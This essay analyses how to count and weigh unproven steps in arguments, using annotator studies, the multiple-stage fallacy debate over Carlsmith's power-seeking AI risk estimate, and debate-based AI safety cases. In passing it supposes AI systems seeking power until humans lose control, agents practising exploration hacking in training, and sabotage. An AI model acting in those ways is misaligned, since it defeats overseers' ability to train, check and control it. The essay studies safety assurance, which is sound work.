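Two people tracing the same inference chain may count different numbers of unproven steps even if neither is trying to influence the result. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) paid three annotators to write down the missing premises for the same 500 pairs of claims from online debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair consisted of a user's claim and a more general claim that it supported, and the annotators had to supply whatever was needed to get from the first to the second. They received no further instructions.

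| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of premises per gap | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Pairs that the annotator declined to connect | 1.2% | 3.6% | 14.5% |

The premises that two annotators wrote for the same gap shared only 32% of their words on average. In one pair of claims, a user predicted that marijuana would bring six hours of joy, followed by a paranoia that would start a third world war, and the general claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. Annotator 1 connected the two with six premises, including that paranoia causes war, that war causes aggression and that aggression is a crime. Annotator 3 used only one, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime.

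One of the six premises was that "WWIII" stands for the Third World War. The reader has to know this, but it doesn't fill a gap in the reasoning. *The Problem of Missing Premises* calls it a serious mistake to treat unstated premises and unstated assumptions as the same thing, because an argument may need many assumptions that play no part in the inference. Two careful tracers could therefore get different totals if one lists background assumptions and the other doesn't.

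The averages for the four topics were much closer together, between 2.5 and 2.8 premises per gap, so the average count varied more by annotator than by topic. This doesn't make the counts meaningless, since individual gaps within a topic may differ a lot. Boltužić and Šnajder also had other people rate how similar the two claims in each pair were. Pairs with less similar claims tended to need more premises, though the correlation was weak (−0.22 for the average of the three annotators).

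Labelling the premises was also difficult. Boltužić and Šnajder sorted 50 of them by type (fact, value or policy), complexity, and whether people in general would accept them. Their agreement was 0.42, 0.62 and 0.53 respectively, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The four status labels in a trace may be easier to apply, since "proved" and "measured" are fairly clear, but two people could easily disagree about whether a step is "argued" or "open".

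Short posts by anonymous users are also much vaguer than a safety case, and a tracer works with a checklist, so her results should be more consistent than those of people with no instructions. One could test this by giving several tracers the same theorem and safety claim and comparing their lists.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

The number of steps matters more when somebody multiplies their probabilities. AI safety researchers have argued about this since 2021, when Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. His report divided the catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

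| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
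| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

Critics accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance of the nomination at 75%.

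Arbital gives several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages can produce too low an estimate. People forget to assume success at all the earlier stages when they estimate each probability, or they don't adjust enough for it. For example, a Trump who had already got through four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. Some of the stages may be optional, and a sceptic is tempted to add more. Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and advises against using it at all.

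Defenders reply that the rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the numbers or in the list. They also point out that people make the opposite mistake, and underestimate how unlikely it is for many things all to be true. Refusing to divide a claim can hide how much it requires. Carlsmith accepted that the worry was a real one, and his report has an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. The defenders have the better of this exchange. A single famous forecast doesn't show that staged estimates are usually too low. Yudkowsky's list of habits is still a useful set of things to check.

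The number of stages also explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares used three conditions instead of six, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%. He thought 77% was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But his average probability per stage was about 92%, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith. Six stages at 92% would give roughly 60%, still far above Carlsmith's 5%. Soares took the gap between 5% and 77% as a sign of real disagreement about AI, while a critic in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* guessed that it came mainly from the difference in method. Both could be partly right, since listing more stages may tempt people to give each a lower probability.

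*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the outcome an author chooses to divide into steps can bias the estimate. Carlsmith asked what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur. The reviewer would rather ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this also takes six steps, each with a probability of 61%, humanity has about a 5% chance of reaching safety. If the chance of catastrophe is also 5%, both estimates can be right only if something in between is by far the most likely outcome. Writing the argument in both directions is therefore a good check on the numbers, and Carlsmith's appendix includes a version argued in the other direction.

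A safety case splits the claim that a system is safe into steps, rather than the claim that it will cause a catastrophe. If long lists of steps push probability estimates down, they therefore make the system look less safe than it is. Underestimating safety is better than overestimating it. However, the developer usually writes the list and usually wants to deploy the system, so they have a reason to keep the list short.

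### Traces whose assumptions contain one another

Some comparisons between traces don't depend on how the steps are divided. Suppose traces A and B support the same safety claim, and B needs every assumption in A plus some others. Whenever all of B's assumptions are true, all of A's are too, so A is at least as likely to be sound as B, whatever the probabilities are. The assumptions don't have to be worded the same way, as long as B's together imply A's. In the table of approaches and assumptions that a forum commenter proposed, one approach would have marks only in columns where the other also has them.

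Most pairs of traces won't be related like this. For example, the debate trace and the one that starts from ARC's conjecture each depend on things that the other doesn't, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The October 2026 protocol provides a better test. Take the claim "at most 5% of questions end with someone relying on a false answer". With the July theorem, this depends on 11 unproven rows:

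- Bob can afford the extra computation.
- Training settles, can find the global equilibrium, has exploration hacking as its main obstacle, and was free of it (C3.2 and C4.1 to C4.3).
- Provability and stability hold for nearly all questions.
- Arguments by subclaims lead to the truth, the human judges and their imitation are accurate, and M has no other important problem (C4.4, C5.1, C5.2 and C4X.1).

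With the October protocol, a sensitivity of 2 and three levels, the developers can run 23 debates on each answer and discard any answer that loses a debate. A false answer then gets through less than 5% of the time, even if training went badly. Only the four rows in the last item remain, provided the combining rules are simple enough for Bob's calculation.

But the October trace also adds an assumption, that the developers run all the debates and discard the losers, so it is not quite a subset of the July trace. If the claim specifies a datacentre where this procedure is already in force, the October trace no longer needs this assumption, and its remaining assumptions form a strict subset of July's. The comparison is reliable only if both traces describe exactly the same setting.

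### Counting with one claim and one set of rows

When neither trace contains the other, a count can still be informative if the same person divides both in the same way. For debate before and after October, it gives these results:

| Claim | Rows | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of questions end with someone relying on a false answer | As in the debate table | 11 | 5 |
| The same | Merged into computation, training, conditions on the argument, truth of its results, and running the debates | 4 | 2 |
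| The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes | As in the debate table | 19 | 13 |
| The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and it answers most questions | As in the debate table | 19 | 19 |

The October protocol has fewer unproven steps for the first claim with either set of rows, so that result doesn't depend on how finely the tracer divides the steps. But the difference is six steps with one set and two with the other, so the size of the improvement means nothing by itself. The last line shows no improvement, because an agent can't answer most questions unless its training succeeds and it can defend its answers, and that requires nearly all the old rows again. Depending on the claim and the set of rows, someone could truthfully report that the October paper removed six unproven steps or none.

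A fixed set of rows also limits how much a forgotten assumption can distort the comparison. Li and colleagues require people to be able to tell easily whether correct answers to the subclaims would settle the original claim. If they can't tell, the protocol rejects that way of dividing the question, even if it is valid. None of the rows covers this requirement. A tracer who adds a row for it should then check whether the July protocol needs something similar. It does, because no recursive debate can work if the subclaims don't settle the claim. Both counts therefore rise by one, and the difference between them stays the same.

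Counts of unproven steps would be comparable across companies only if the companies used the same template. According to Barrett and colleagues, standards for car electronics (ISO 26262) and aircraft software (DO-178C) can define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard. Each developer currently decides how much assurance work is enough, and would also decide what counts as a step.

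### Which premises matter most

Instead of asking how many premises there are, we can ask what the argument loses without each of them. Adams and Levine defined a "degree of essentialness" for this. Call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows once you remove the whole set, and minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. For each premise, find the smallest minimal essential set that contains it. If that set has k members, the premise has degree 1/k, and if there is no such set, it has degree 0. Writing eᵢ for the degree of premise Aᵢ, the uncertainty of the conclusion satisfies

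u(C) ≤ e₁u(A₁) + … + eₙu(Aₙ).

This is Adams's bound with a weight on each doubt. It holds because the false premises must include a minimal essential set whenever the conclusion is false. If that set has k members, each has a degree of at least 1/k, so their degrees add up to at least 1.

Suppose the developers of the research agent have two arguments for its safety, one based on debate and one on its internals. Each has a separate premise with an uncertainty of 10%, and both rely on the premise that human experts can recognise sabotage, which has an uncertainty of 5%. Removing the shared premise destroys both arguments, so it has degree 1. If the shared premise stays, destroying both arguments requires removing the other two premises together, so each of those has degree 1/2. The bound is therefore 0.05 + (1/2 × 0.10) + (1/2 × 0.10) = 0.15, whereas the plain sum would be 0.25. Reducing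 the uncertainty of the shared premise by one percentage point lowers the bound twice as much as the same reduction in either of the others.

In the earlier example of a majority vote, where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, each of the 66 has degree 1/17. Bob also gives each of them a weight of 1/17 when he chooses a paper in the October protocol.

The July result is uninformative for the debate trace because the trace joins all its rows with "and", so every row has degree 1 and none ranks above another. With October debates on every answer, seven rows, including all those about exploration hacking, drop to degree 0 for the claim about unacceptable outcomes, and the rest stay at 1. This adds nothing to what the comparison of assumptions established. Essentialness becomes useful once a case has more than one line of argument.

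It also changes less than a plain total when the steps are counted differently. If a tracer splits the shared premise in two, both halves still have degree 1. Merging rows is riskier. If she combined the two separate premises above into one row, that row would get degree 1, as if both arguments depended on it. So she should never merge rows that belong to different arguments.

### Ranking doubts by what it takes to resolve them

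Developers mostly need to know what to work on next, so they can rank the doubts without adding them up. Barrett and colleagues score each doubt by adding the gain in confidence to the probability that the doubt is justified, then dividing the sum by the effort. They also consider how much a doubt affects the logic of the argument.

Dividing by effort makes the ranking fairly robust to splitting a doubt into smaller ones. The invented calculation for the debate sketch included a 10% doubt about whether training had reached the right equilibrium. Suppose exploration hacking accounts for all of that doubt and would take ten months to resolve. Resolving it would raise overall confidence from 0.73 to 0.81, so its score is (0.08 + 0.10)/10 = 0.018. If someone splits the doubt into two equal parts, each has half the gain, half the probability and half the work, so each scores (0.04 + 0.05)/5 =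 0.018 and keeps the same place relative to everything else on the list.

The October protocol exposes a weakness in this score. With debates on every answer, exploration hacking no longer affects whether the agent is safe, so resolving it adds nothing to confidence in the safety claim. Its score should fall to zero, but it only falls to 0.10/10 = 0.010, because the formula adds the probability that the doubt is justified whether or not the doubt matters. A careful developer would delete the defeater from her list, but only if she noticed it had become irrelevant. Dividing the gain alone by the effort fixes this, since the score then falls from 0.008 to zero, and it is just as robust to splitting. A developer whose safety claim also covered the usefulness of answers would keep exploration hacking on her list, because an agent that holds back in training may never learn to give useful ones.
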